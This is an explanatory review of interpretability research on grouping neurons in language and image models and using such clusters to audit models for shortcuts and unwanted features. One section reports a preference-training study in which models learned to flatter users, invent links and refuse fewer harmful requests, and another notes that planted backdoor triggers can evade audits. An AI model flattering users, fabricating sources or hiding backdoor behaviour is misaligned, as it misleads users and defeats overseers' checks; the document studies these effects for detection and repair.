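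MLP neurons now look like a reasonable place to start when clustering a language model. Using them requires no second network, and researchers can ablate them exactly. Sparse autoencoder features remain useful for the running total between layers, where the units have little meaning of their own. But most of this evidence concerns how well people can describe individual neurons, or how few of them a task needs. It doesn't show that two functions use different sets of neurons. Researchers could test that directly by applying Saha and colleagues' comparison of permutations with rotations to MLP neurons and measuring the effects of ablation.

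## Groups of neurons in language models

Most studies of neurons in language models start from a task the researcher has picked, such as addition, and look for the neurons involved in it, so they can't find a group for a task nobody thought of. Shilov and colleagues, at Goodfire, instead gave Llama-3.1-8B ten million pieces of text, looked for groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly mattered to the same predictions, and only then tried to work out what each group did.

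### Building communities from attributions

Each prompt stops partway through a text, and the model predicts the next token. To estimate how much a neuron contributed to that prediction, the team calculated its attribution:

*a* = |*h* · ∂ log *p*(*ŷ*)/∂*h*|

Here *h* is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, and *p*(*ŷ*) is the probability of the model's top choice for the next token. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 has an attribution of 0.6, so zeroing it should multiply the probability by about e^−0.6, or 0.55. This is an estimate, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and zeroing a neuron can be a large change.

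For each prompt, the team kept the five neurons with the highest attributions in each of the first 30 layers. They left out the last two layers because too many neurons there contributed to each prediction. A neuron's profile is the list of prompts for which it was in its layer's top five. This profile reflects both what activates the neuron and how it affects predictions, since the attribution is zero if the neuron is inactive or if the prediction doesn't depend on it.

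The team then counted how many prompts each pair of neurons had in common. Raw counts favour neurons that make the list for many prompts. Two neurons that each make it for a million of the ten million prompts would share about 100,000 by chance, while two that each make it for 1,000 would share 0.1 on average. The team therefore converted each count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the count expected by chance. They linked two neurons only if they shared at least five prompts and had a z-score of at least 8.

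They then ran Leiden on the links, using the constant Potts model instead of *Q* as the score. This model adds up the strength of every link inside a group and subtracts a fixed penalty γ for every pair of members, so a group raises the score only if its average link is stronger than γ. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the size of the whole network, the model avoids the resolution limit that affects *Q*. A higher γ gives smaller, tighter groups. No single value suited every behaviour, so they used six values from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always-on" neurons, which ranked in the top five for more than 20% of prompts, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons, which they call communities.

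The team partly guided the search by adding about 500,000 prompts that targeted behaviours they already expected to rely on few neurons, including grammar in other languages, computer code and quiz answers.

### Necessary and sufficient

The team tested the communities on new prompts and measured the change in the model's prediction as a KL divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the normal probability of each possible next token and *q* is its probability after the intervention. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes, and 0.69 if the model was certain of one token and the intervention halves that token's probability.

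| Test | What the team zeroed in the tested layers | Divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The layer test is included because some layers hardly matter to a given prompt, so any group of neurons in them would look sufficient. A community counts as explaining a prompt if it passes all three tests in the same set of layers, which can be some or all of the layers it spans.

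### The "an" community and the copying community

Six neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, make the model put a word starting with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential". Without these neurons, it predicts "crucial", which fits the meaning but is ungrammatical after "an".

On 8,000 randomly chosen prompts that end in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had very little effect. When the team instead kept only those six neurons and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. Within these layers, ten neurons therefore account for nearly all of the MLPs' effect on this prediction. The other layers and the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, stayed intact throughout.

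The community is also specific. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed the tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an".

To see how the six neurons work together, the team tested every subset of them on 100 prompts, setting the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones.

| Members still working | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
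| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect on its own, but losing it barely matters while the other five are working. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

By contrast, a community of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 depends heavily on one neuron. The community helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" in a passage about a file called Delta.exe. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A community can therefore consist of six neurons that are near-substitutes for one another, or of one indispensable neuron and other neurons that support it, and the clustering alone doesn't show which.

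### How much the communities explain

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure was 8.7% for at least four layers at once and 3.3% for at least twelve. Even for these prompts, the explanation is partial because it covers only what the tested layers contribute.

With so many communities and sets of layers to try, some communities will pass by chance. To estimate how many, the team shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which changes each community's members but not its size. In a smaller experiment that used one million prompts to find the groups, the real communities explained 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled ones explained 2.9%. The real groupings clearly matter, but the shuffled ones still reached almost a third of their coverage. One possible reason is that a single powerful neuron, like the one in the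 copying community, can make any group that contains it pass.

The same experiment compared other ways of choosing each layer's top five. Ranking neurons by gradient alone explained 6.3% of prompts. Ranking them by activation alone explained 2.5 to 2.7%, no better than shuffled communities. Knowing which neurons respond most strongly to a prompt therefore helped little in finding groups that affect the prediction. This fits the gap between response and effect that Lange and colleagues found in small networks.

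A language model then sorted into classes the 5,281 communities from one resolution (γ = 256) that explained at least ten prompts. The last column gives shares of the prompts these communities explain, not of all prompts.

| Class | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding down a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
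| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing part of a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The communities mostly do routine work on wording and layout. For example, one community of two neurons lowers the probability of "fraction" and related words. In a sentence about what "we could conceivably give", the probability of "fractions" rises from 0.21 to 0.74 without those neurons. Few communities deal with grammar, but the model uses them constantly. Shilov and colleagues warn that some of the class labels may be wrong or too broad.

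The other 90% of prompts may rely on larger sets of neurons, or the method may have missed the groups involved. It covers only the last token, so in "2+5=" it can't find neurons that act at the "2" or the "5". Leiden also puts each neuron in at most one community at each resolution, even if the neuron contributes to several. The number of communities is not a fixed property of the model, because the results depend on the text and on the resolution, γ. The best single value of γ explains 5.7% of prompts, compared with 10.3% for all six values together.

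### Inside the "addition neurons"

One community of eight neurons, in layers 18 and 19, performs addition. Feucht and colleagues had already found 28 "addition neurons", all in layer 18, by a more targeted method. They first looked for a small set of directions that carries the answer, so that copying only the activity along those directions from one prompt to another also transfers the answer. They then picked the neurons whose output weights point mostly along those directions, using a cut-off they chose by eye.

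The two methods' results partly overlap. When Shilov and colleagues ranked the neurons in layer 18 by their average attribution on addition prompts, the top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had linked to that task.

The label "addition neurons" is too narrow in one respect, because the model also uses these neurons to answer questions about weekdays. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts the result to February in later layers. It uses many of the same neurons for this as for ordinary sums.

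| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |

In another respect the label is too broad, because the 28 neurons fall into six clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster works like a dial with as many positions as its period. For 18 + 4, the dial with period 10 should point to 2, the last digit of 22, and the dial with period 2 should point to "even". Each neuron pushes its cluster's dial in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the neuron's activation, and together the pushes add up to roughly the right position.

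The different periods complement each other. On a dial with 100 positions, 22 and 23 are only 3.6 degrees apart and easy to confuse, but they are on opposite sides of the dial with two positions. The numbers 22 and 32 share a position on the short dials but not on the longer ones.

Feucht and colleagues first sorted these 28 neurons by how their activations vary with the sum. Hierarchical clustering of the output weights alone then gave the same groups, so the neurons in this set that respond similarly also have similar effects.

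The ablations only partly support the split. Feucht and colleagues report removing just one cluster by itself, the pair of neurons with period 2, which led to answers of the wrong parity. A double dissociation would also require removing another cluster and finding a different kind of error. The two neurons with period 100 are a good candidate because their profiles suggest that they matter only for ordinary addition, where sums can be large. Removing them should cause errors on large sums but not on questions about months.

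There are probably more than 28 addition neurons. When only these 28 were active in layer 18, most of the extra errors involved two large numbers, so the cut-off may have excluded other neurons with long periods.

### Several kinds of "language neuron"

Another common label is "language-specific neuron", for a neuron that responds differently to one language. In their work on neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues found many of these neurons throughout the model, but none that controls the output language by itself. They suggest that some handle subcategories, such as one part of speech in one language.

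The usual way to find language neurons is to count how often each neuron's activation is positive in each language, then pick the neurons that are positive mostly in a few languages. This ignores the size of the activation, so it would miss a neuron whose activation is always positive but much larger in French.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations in different languages. The overlap between two languages is ∫ min(*p*(*v*), *q*(*v*)) d*v*, where *p* and *q* are the distributions of the activation *v* in each language. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For example, two bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart have an overlap of 0.32.

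The researchers recorded activations in seven languages. For each neuron, they split the languages into two sets whose activations overlapped as little as possible, and named the neuron after the smaller set. They kept only the neurons with the lowest 1% of overlaps. The algorithm therefore clusters languages separately for each neuron, and neurons with the same smaller set form a group.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,972 neurons were specific to one language. The team ablated each language's neurons in two ways, by setting them to zero and by setting each to its average activation in the other languages. The table gives the resulting rise in the model's loss on Wikipedia text in the same language.

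| Language | Neurons | Rise after zeroing | Rise after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 0.01 | 1.47 |
| Spanish | 616 | 0.17 | 1.84 |
| French | 780 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Japanese | 247 | 0.83 | 1.60 |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Chinese | 27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The loss on a group's own language rose by 1.2 on average, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a third. The loss on the other languages rose by 0.006 on average. As a control, the team shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, and the loss rose by 0.013. Since six of the seven groups each impair predictions mainly in their own language, this is good evidence that the "language neurons" include several separate populations.

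The English row shows that the effect of ablation can depend on the value the neurons are set to. Zeroing the 188 neurons did almost nothing, but setting them to their average in other languages did great damage. About 70% of them have a negative average activation in English, and this model's activation function never goes below about −0.28, so these neurons are already close to zero in English and zeroing them changes little. Across the whole English group, the average activation is 0.05 in English and 0.69 in the other languages, so many "English neurons" are better described as neurons for languages other than English.

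The researchers then tested whether English neurons with positive averages function differently from those with negative averages. To switch the model into or out of English, they set these neurons to suitable values and adjusted the other language's neurons to match. They then recorded how often the model wrote in the intended language.

| English neurons adjusted | Success switching into English | Success switching out of English |
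|---|---|---|
| 68 with a positive average in English | 96% | 15% |
| 68 with a negative average in English | 43% | 76% |

Each group is better at one of the two switches, so the result can't be due to one group being more powerful overall. The separation is incomplete, though, because the negative group still switched the model into English 43% of the time. The result also comes from steering the model rather than from removing the neurons.

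"Chinese neuron" is also a poor label because about 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese are associated with another language too, most often Japanese, which shares many of its characters. Averaging the 232 neurons specific to Chinese and Japanese together raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The test included only seven languages, so other labels may hide similar sharing. For example, some "Spanish neurons" might respond just as strongly to Portuguese.

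### Groups that share neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, let a neuron belong to several groups by factorising the matrix of activations:

*A* ≈ *ZY*

The matrix *A* has a row for each neuron and a column for each token. Each column of *Z* is a group, with a weight for every neuron, and each entry of *Y* is the strength of one group at one token. The entries of *Y* can't be negative, so groups can be added together but not subtracted. The method keeps only the largest weights in each column of *Z*, and a neuron can have a large weight in several groups.

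Shafran and colleagues compared the groups for the seven days and found a core of neurons common to all seven, plus some exclusive to each day. They then amplified these sets in GPT-2 Large while it continued the words "I think that", and measured the change in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

| Neurons amplified | Change for their own day | Change for the other days |
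|---|---|---|
| Shared core | 4.7 to 6.0 for all seven days | None left to compare |
| Exclusive to Tuesday | 0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Exclusive to Thursday | 4.5 | −1.7 to 0.6 |
| Exclusive to Saturday | 2.4 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Exclusive to Sunday | 2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The term "weekday neurons" covers a general set and seven specialised ones, which don't all work in the same way. Tuesday's neurons mostly suppress the other days, while Thursday's mostly promote Thursday. Amplifying a neuron shows only what it can do, so ablation would be needed to find out whether the model relies on Monday's neurons to tell Monday from Tuesday.

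The team also factorised the groups themselves into progressively fewer groups. In GPT-2 Small, this merged the groups for single days into broader ones, such as the weekend and then the days of the week. Some merging is inevitable with fewer groups. The core of neurons shared by all seven days is stronger evidence of a hierarchy, because the factorisation didn't have to give the days any neurons in common.

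### Dividing up the whole network

Shilov and colleagues leave most neurons out of their communities, but Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) assign every neuron to a module in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. They set the number of modules to 10, 15 or 20, and the modules' names changed with the setting. They sort the texts at the same time, so each module consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts that activate them.

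The algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever module gives the highest score. The score is the average activation inside the modules multiplied by a balance term, which is the harmonic mean of the module sizes. A module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. For example, if ten neurons and ten texts are split evenly between two modules, both sizes are 25 and the balance term is 25. If one module gets nine neurons and nine texts and the other gets one of each, the sizes are 81 and 1 and the balance term falls to about 2.

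Without this term, one module could contain nearly all the neurons. The term makes the algorithm favour modules of similar size, but there is no obvious reason why a model would use as many neurons for translation as for mathematics. Module sizes therefore don't reliably measure how much of the network each function uses.

Yu and colleagues judged the modules partly by whether a simple classifier could identify a text's type from each module's average activity. In the largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the classifier was right 75% of the time with 10 modules and 82% with 15, compared with 71% and 79% for modules found by k-means. The new modules are a little more informative about the text, but this test doesn't show whether the model needs them. For example, a "programming" module could be active whenever the model reads code, even if the model could write code without it.

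*Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) uses groups from a technique that reduces the computation needed to run a model. The technique divides the neurons in each MLP layer into equal-sized "experts" by clustering their input weights, so that the model can skip unneeded experts. This gave 128 experts per layer in the language model Mistral 7B.

Separately, they selected the neurons that were unusually active on one kind of text and removed enough of them to cut accuracy on that text by 20%. The side effects often made sense. For example, removing neurons selected for biomedical papers also harmed answers to questions on medicine and anatomy. But removing neurons selected for philosophy papers harmed predictions on European Parliament proceedings more than removing the neurons selected for those proceedings.

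The selected neurons were concentrated in certain experts, more so in the early and late layers than in the middle. The ablations removed these neurons, not whole experts, so they don't show that each expert has its own function.

Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the selection of neurons for each subject in a copy of the model with random weights. Pairs of subjects whose neurons overlapped heavily in the trained model tended to overlap in the random one as well. Training mostly reduced overlap between unrelated subjects and preserved or increased it between related ones. They used only one random copy, but the overlap in the random model suggests that some of the apparent organisation comes from the texts, since two sets of medical papers, for example, share many words.

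### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that reappear across five GPT-2 models differing only in random seed. They calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues found that between 1 and 5% of the neurons were "universal", meaning that they had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. Most of these had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families. The researchers used the neurons' weights to identify several roles, such as switching off parts of the attention mechanism, making the model's next-token prediction more or less certain, and raising or lowering the probability of a whole set of tokens.

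Most neurons fail this stability check, but they may still have a function. Two models could perform the same computation with differently mixed neurons, and comparing single neurons would miss the match. Comparing whole communities between training runs would be a fairer test of groups like the six "an" neurons, since losing any one of them has little effect.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through training, again in five models. They appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly raised the loss, and ablating those in the first layer changed predictions the most. The universal neurons therefore matter as a set, but showing that the families have different functions would require removing one family at a time and comparing the effects.

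## Using clusters to audit a model for unwanted features

Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have Chinese watermarks, so a network can learn to recognise cartons partly by the watermark. Researchers call this a shortcut, or a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The network's accuracy on cartons won't expose the shortcut if the test photographs have watermarks too. Averaging responses across a layer won't expose it either, because only a few of the layer's hundreds of units respond to watermarks.

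An auditor wants clustering to find those few units and any that respond to other artefacts, such as rulers in medical photographs, or to sensitive attributes, such as skin colour. This task is narrower than counting the kinds of unit in a layer, but the relevant groups may be very small.

### Outlier units in ImageNet models

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) reasoned that watermarks have little to do with recognising objects, so a unit that detects them should differ from most other units in its layer. They measured the difference between two units, A and B, as follows.

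1. Collect several images that strongly activate each unit. These can come from a data set, by splitting it into blocks and taking the most activating image in each, or the researcher can synthesise them from random noise.
2. Calculate the average activations of A and B on A's images, which gives a pair of numbers. Do the same for B's images.
3. Treat the two pairs as arrows and find the angle θ between them. The distance is √((1 − cos θ)/2).

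If two units each respond at 10 to their own images and at 8 to the other's, their vectors are (10, 8) and (8, 10), and the distance between them is 0.11. If neither responds to the other's images, the vectors are (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the distance is 0.71. A second version of the measure records the responses of every unit in the layer, so each vector has hundreds of numbers instead of two.

The distance between two units depends on a handful of images, so a person can look at those images to see why the units are close. In ResNet18, an image classifier, the output units for "zebra" and "lionfish" are close because both animals have stripes. The output units for "broom" and "safe" are also close, and the images that activate both have watermarks.

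Bykov and colleagues used the local outlier factor to find unusual units automatically. This score compares how crowded a unit's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. They usually flagged about the top 1% of units, but only the top 0.25% in the image half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions.

| Network | Units examined | Units flagged | Artefact detectors reported among them |
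|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 6 | One for Chinese characters |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | Four for Chinese characters |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | One for Chinese characters |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 6 | One for white backgrounds |

To check the Chinese-character detectors, the team added random characters to copies of ordinary images and measured how well each unit distinguished the copies from the originals. The score, AUC, is the chance that an image with added characters activates the unit more than one without. Unit 154 in ResNet18 scored 0.94, the highest in its layer. Its nearest neighbours also responded to the characters, so the team found a group of these detectors by starting from one flagged unit.

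Bykov and colleagues analyzed these units' responses here without ablating them, so it is unclear how much the network's classifications depend on the units. But when they fed the network the synthetic images for the group, it mostly classified them as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom", which suggests that the units affect its output.

The detectors can also survive further training. The team retrained all of DenseNet121's weights on chest X-rays. A unit that detected Latin text scored 0.84 before and 0.81 afterwards. Someone who builds a medical model from a general one may therefore inherit its text detectors. Earlier researchers had found a pneumonia model that used marks on X-rays as a shortcut.

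To test the method where the answer was known, the team trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then tried to pick out the ten digit outputs as outliers. The distance and outlier method they had used on ResNet18 achieved an AUC of 0.87. With ordinary correlation as the distance, the same outlier method scored 0.53, hardly better than guessing. A different outlier method scored 1.00 with correlation, so the choice of outlier method can matter as much as the choice of distance.

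Being unusual doesn't make a unit harmful. Most of the flagged CLIP units seemed to detect rare but natural things. CLIP also had a cluster of units for pornographic images, but the team found it by inspecting a map of the layer, not by outlier detection.

### Searching units by meaning

An outlier score doesn't identify what a unit detects, so someone has to look at the images. Later methods use models like CLIP for much of this work. These models represent a picture and a fitting caption as similar vectors (lists of numbers). In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), Dreyer, Berend and colleagues usually take the 30 images that activate a unit most and crop each one to the part that matters for the activation. They convert each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors, written ϑ, is the unit's profile.

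An auditor can then search a layer by typing a word. The score for a unit is

*s*(*t*, ϑ) − *s*(*e*, ϑ),

where *s* is cosine similarity, *t* is the vector for the text and *e* is the vector for an empty text. To label a unit, the method picks the highest-scoring phrase from a list, or leaves the unit unlabelled if nothing scores well enough. Units with the same label form a group. To compare two networks, the method finds each unit's closest match in the other network and averages the similarities.

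In one comparison, a version of ResNet50 had a unit for mop-like textures that it used for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. A version trained longer had a separate unit for the dog.

These groups depend on what the images mean, which doesn't always match how the network uses them. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. The stripes are similar in meaning, but a network that has to distinguish the animals may use them quite differently.

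A search for "person" in the longer-trained ResNet50 found units with more specific triggers, including one for hijabs and one for people with dark skin. The label "person" is therefore too broad for an auditor concerned about sensitive attributes. The network also used the dark-skin unit to recognise steel drums, which could make its answers depend on the skin colour of people in the picture.

Dreyer and colleagues then audited the class "ox" in more detail. They listed valid features, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees. They also estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer "ox". Some of the contributing units responded to palm trees, carts or Indian people, all of which often appear in photographs of oxen.

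To test whether this mattered, they generated pictures containing these three things but no ox. With only one of the three present, the network's "ox" scores were easy to distinguish from its scores for real oxen (AUC above 0.98). With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

They also compared ResNet50 with VGG-16, in which they had found no palm-tree unit among those relevant to "ox". Replacing a savanna background with palm trees affected ResNet50 much more than VGG-16. This is good evidence that the labels predicted a real difference between the networks, even though they changed the pictures instead of ablating the units.

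In 26 other classes, some of the relevant units responded to spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". However, the lists of valid features had only about 15 phrases per class, so a unit that matches none of them may detect a legitimate feature that the list left out.

The method produces its vectors without human intervention, but someone still has to decide which features are acceptable and inspect the units that match nothing on the list. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the institute where the team works, described the method as functioning without human intervention when it announced the publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) similarly labels the units of networks that read mammograms, using a vision-language model trained on mammography.

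### A melanoma detector

Dreyer and colleagues also audited a VGG-16 network trained to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They embedded its units using a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions, then compared them with the signs dermatologists look for, including asymmetry, ragged borders and varied colour, and with artefacts earlier studies had reported.

Some units responded to valid signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others responded to rulers, blue plasters or reddened skin. The network used the plaster and red-skin units mainly as evidence against melanoma, while the ruler units counted slightly more towards melanoma.

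Overall accuracy would not expose this shortcut. None of the test images with plasters or red skin showed a melanoma, so answering "not melanoma" whenever a plaster appeared would always be right on the test set. But the model could miss a melanoma in a patient who also has a plaster.

The team tried two remedies. In the first, they pruned 40 units they had labelled as responding to artefacts, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer. In the second, they retrained the network after removing images with artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts onto random training images, so that artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. Both remedies raised accuracy on images without artefacts. For melanoma, it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

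The team added plasters, rulers or a red tint to clean test images to measure how much these artefacts still affected the network. Pruning reduced their effect only slightly. When the team added the red tint to images of conditions other than melanoma, the pruned network's accuracy still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts.

The 40 units may well respond to artefacts, but the network evidently relied on other units too. The red-skin units count as evidence against melanoma, yet the tint made the network mistake more of the other conditions for melanoma, possibly because it changes the colour of the lesion itself and so affects units that respond to valid signs. Whatever the reason, deleting a labelled group doesn't guarantee that its feature has stopped affecting the output.

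### Preferences that cancel out on average

Auditors can also look for unwanted features before a model learns them. Developers often refine a language model with preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) analysed 259,842 pairs of responses from Dolci, a public data set, and used clusters to predict what a model would learn from it.

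They first trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the activity of Llama-3.1-8B. They linked features that tended to be active in the same texts and used the Leiden algorithm to find 814 clusters of features. They then clustered the pairs of responses by which features appeared in either response. They ignored which response was chosen, which avoids one form of double dipping because the preference doesn't influence the clusters.

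For each pair of responses, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of the response's tokens. The average over a feature cluster is *u*, and the quantity of interest is

Δ = (average *u* inside a data cluster) − (average *u* outside it).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts ask for something dangerous. For a cluster of refusal features, the average *u* is −0.45 on those prompts and +0.05 on the other 900. Δ for the dangerous prompts is therefore −0.5, which means the data reward the model for complying with them. The average over all 1,000 prompts is zero, so it would not show this. Comparing the two groups also removes biases they share, such as chosen responses being longer and therefore activating more features.

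Bhalla and colleagues ranked the combinations of feature cluster and data cluster by the size of the effect, and ran a version of the *t*-test that allows for unequal variances. They also split the data in half and kept only combinations for which Δ had the same sign in both halves. This filter is weak on its own, because a combination with no real effect would pass half the time.

For a much better check, the team trained the model and compared its responses before and after DPO on prompts from Dolci. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variance in how much each feature cluster changed (*R*² = 0.9). The prompts came from the same data set, so the predictions could be less accurate for new kinds of prompt.

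One prediction was that Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, because in some parts of the data the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. On separate safety benchmarks, the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO, and so did three other models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The team also grouped the prompts by their own features, to look for preferences that apply only to particular kinds of request. These predictions were less accurate, with an *R*² of 0.58, probably because many prompt clusters contained only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. Even so, they led the team to four specific habits that grew stronger after DPO:

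- flattering users who ask about physics
- writing questionable fan fiction
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- adding links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive topics

The team tried to remove unwanted behaviors by filtering the data, changing the model's activity or prompts during training, and reward shaping, which subtracts a multiple of a feature's score from the reward. Reward shaping most reliably restored refusals of harmful requests without making the model refuse harmless ones. The best remedies for the four specific behaviors reduced them on average, but the effect was statistically reliable only for invented links.

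The fan fiction habit persisted after the team filtered out matching examples. They found a larger cluster of such examples in the data from an earlier stage of training, so the model may have learned the habit before DPO strengthened it. As with the melanoma detector, finding the unwanted feature was easier than removing it.

### Why clustering misses rare groups

The groups an auditor cares about may be too small for ordinary clustering to find. Suppose a layer has 400 units, of which 392 form a round cloud with standard deviation *s* along each axis. The other eight respond to watermarks, and the centre of their group is a distance *d* from the centre of the cloud.

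With two clusters, k-means looks for the split that most reduces the squared error, which is the total squared distance from each unit to its cluster's centre. Splitting *N* units into groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ reduces this error by *n*₁*n*₂/*N* times the squared distance between the groups' centres.

- Isolating the eight units removes (8 × 392/400)*d*², or 7.84*d*².
- Cutting the other 392 in half gives two groups of 196 whose centres are about 1.6*s* apart. This removes (196 × 196/392) × (1.6*s*)², or about 250*s*².

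Isolating the eight is therefore the better split only if *d* is more than about 5.6*s*. The necessary distance rises to between 6*s* and 7*s* if k-means can cut the cloud at right angles to the direction of the eight, because they then all land in the same half, which improves that split. At 5*s*, the watermark units would be plainly separate on a plot along that direction, but k-means would still put them in a cluster with about half of the ordinary units.

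Asking for more clusters helps, but the algorithm may use most of the extra clusters to divide the ordinary units into smaller groups. Outlier detection and density-based clustering are better suited because neither works by minimizing the total squared error. In DBSCAN, a common density-based algorithm, the researcher chooses a radius and a minimum number of units. A unit is dense if at least that many units, usually including itself, lie within the radius. Dense units within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, and a unit counts as noise if it is not dense and has no dense unit within the radius.

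| Method | When it can find the eight units | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| k-means with two clusters | They are at least 6*s* to 7*s* away | It cuts the ordinary units in half |
| Local outlier factor | It compares each unit with more than seven neighbours | It flags a fixed share of units, even in a harmless layer |
| DBSCAN | The minimum is eight or less, and the radius is smaller than the gap | It treats the group as noise, or merges it with the rest |

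The number of neighbours matters because the eight watermark units may be close to each other. If the local outlier factor is computed from only five neighbours, a watermark unit's neighbours may all be other watermark units, so its surroundings look normal. With 20 neighbours, the number Bykov and colleagues used for ResNet18, at least 13 must come from the distant cloud, so the unit stands out.

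The share of units to flag also matters. A limit of 1% would flag four of the 400 units, so it would miss at least half of the group. In DenseNet121, the Latin-text detector appeared among the flagged units only when the team raised the limit from 1% to 3.5%. Outlier detection is therefore most useful as a first step, before examining each flagged unit's neighbours.

DBSCAN can return the whole group at once and doesn't have to report anything in a harmless layer. But it needs a radius, which is hard to choose when profiles have many dimensions. With 40 numbers per profile, two ordinary units are typically about 9*s* apart. A group whose centre is 6*s* from the centre of the cloud is hardly more isolated than an ordinary unit, unless its members are much closer to each other than ordinary units are.

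Some methods exclude small groups by design. Bhalla and colleagues discarded clusters of fewer than four features, so an unwanted behaviour that involved only three features would not have had its own cluster.

### What a clean audit leaves open

An audit may find no suspicious group because the test inputs didn't include the trigger. The melanoma test set, for example, had 2,533 images. If an artefact appears in one image in 10,000, a test set of this size has a 78% chance of not including it. If it appears in one image in 1,000, the test set will probably contain two or three examples. These could easily have little influence on an average over a unit's 20 most activating images, the number the team used for this network.

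A deliberate backdoor would be harder still to find, because whoever plants the trigger can choose something that ordinary inputs never contain.

Synthetic images can reveal features that dataset images miss. One CLIP unit responds to *Star Wars*, but its most activating ImageNet images don't show this because ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures. An image synthesised to activate the unit does show it. However, the search for such an image may miss a rare trigger, especially if the unit also responds to something common.

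Automatic labels can also be wrong. Dreyer and colleagues scored how well labels matched the units in several networks. SemanticLens averaged at most 0.54, slightly below the 0.59 of CLIP-Dissect, an earlier labelling method. Putting "photograph of a" before each label raised its average from 0.50 to 0.54, so the wording of the labels affects the result. If an auditor searches for "ruler" and finds nothing, the network may have no ruler units, or its ruler units may be mislabelled.

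A clean result also doesn't rule out a fault that affects much of a layer. Bykov and colleagues warn that if many units have learned an artefact, those units no longer look unusual. Clustering the units would also miss a feature that the network represents along a direction that doesn't match any single unit, as can happen in the tanh networks Saha and colleagues studied.

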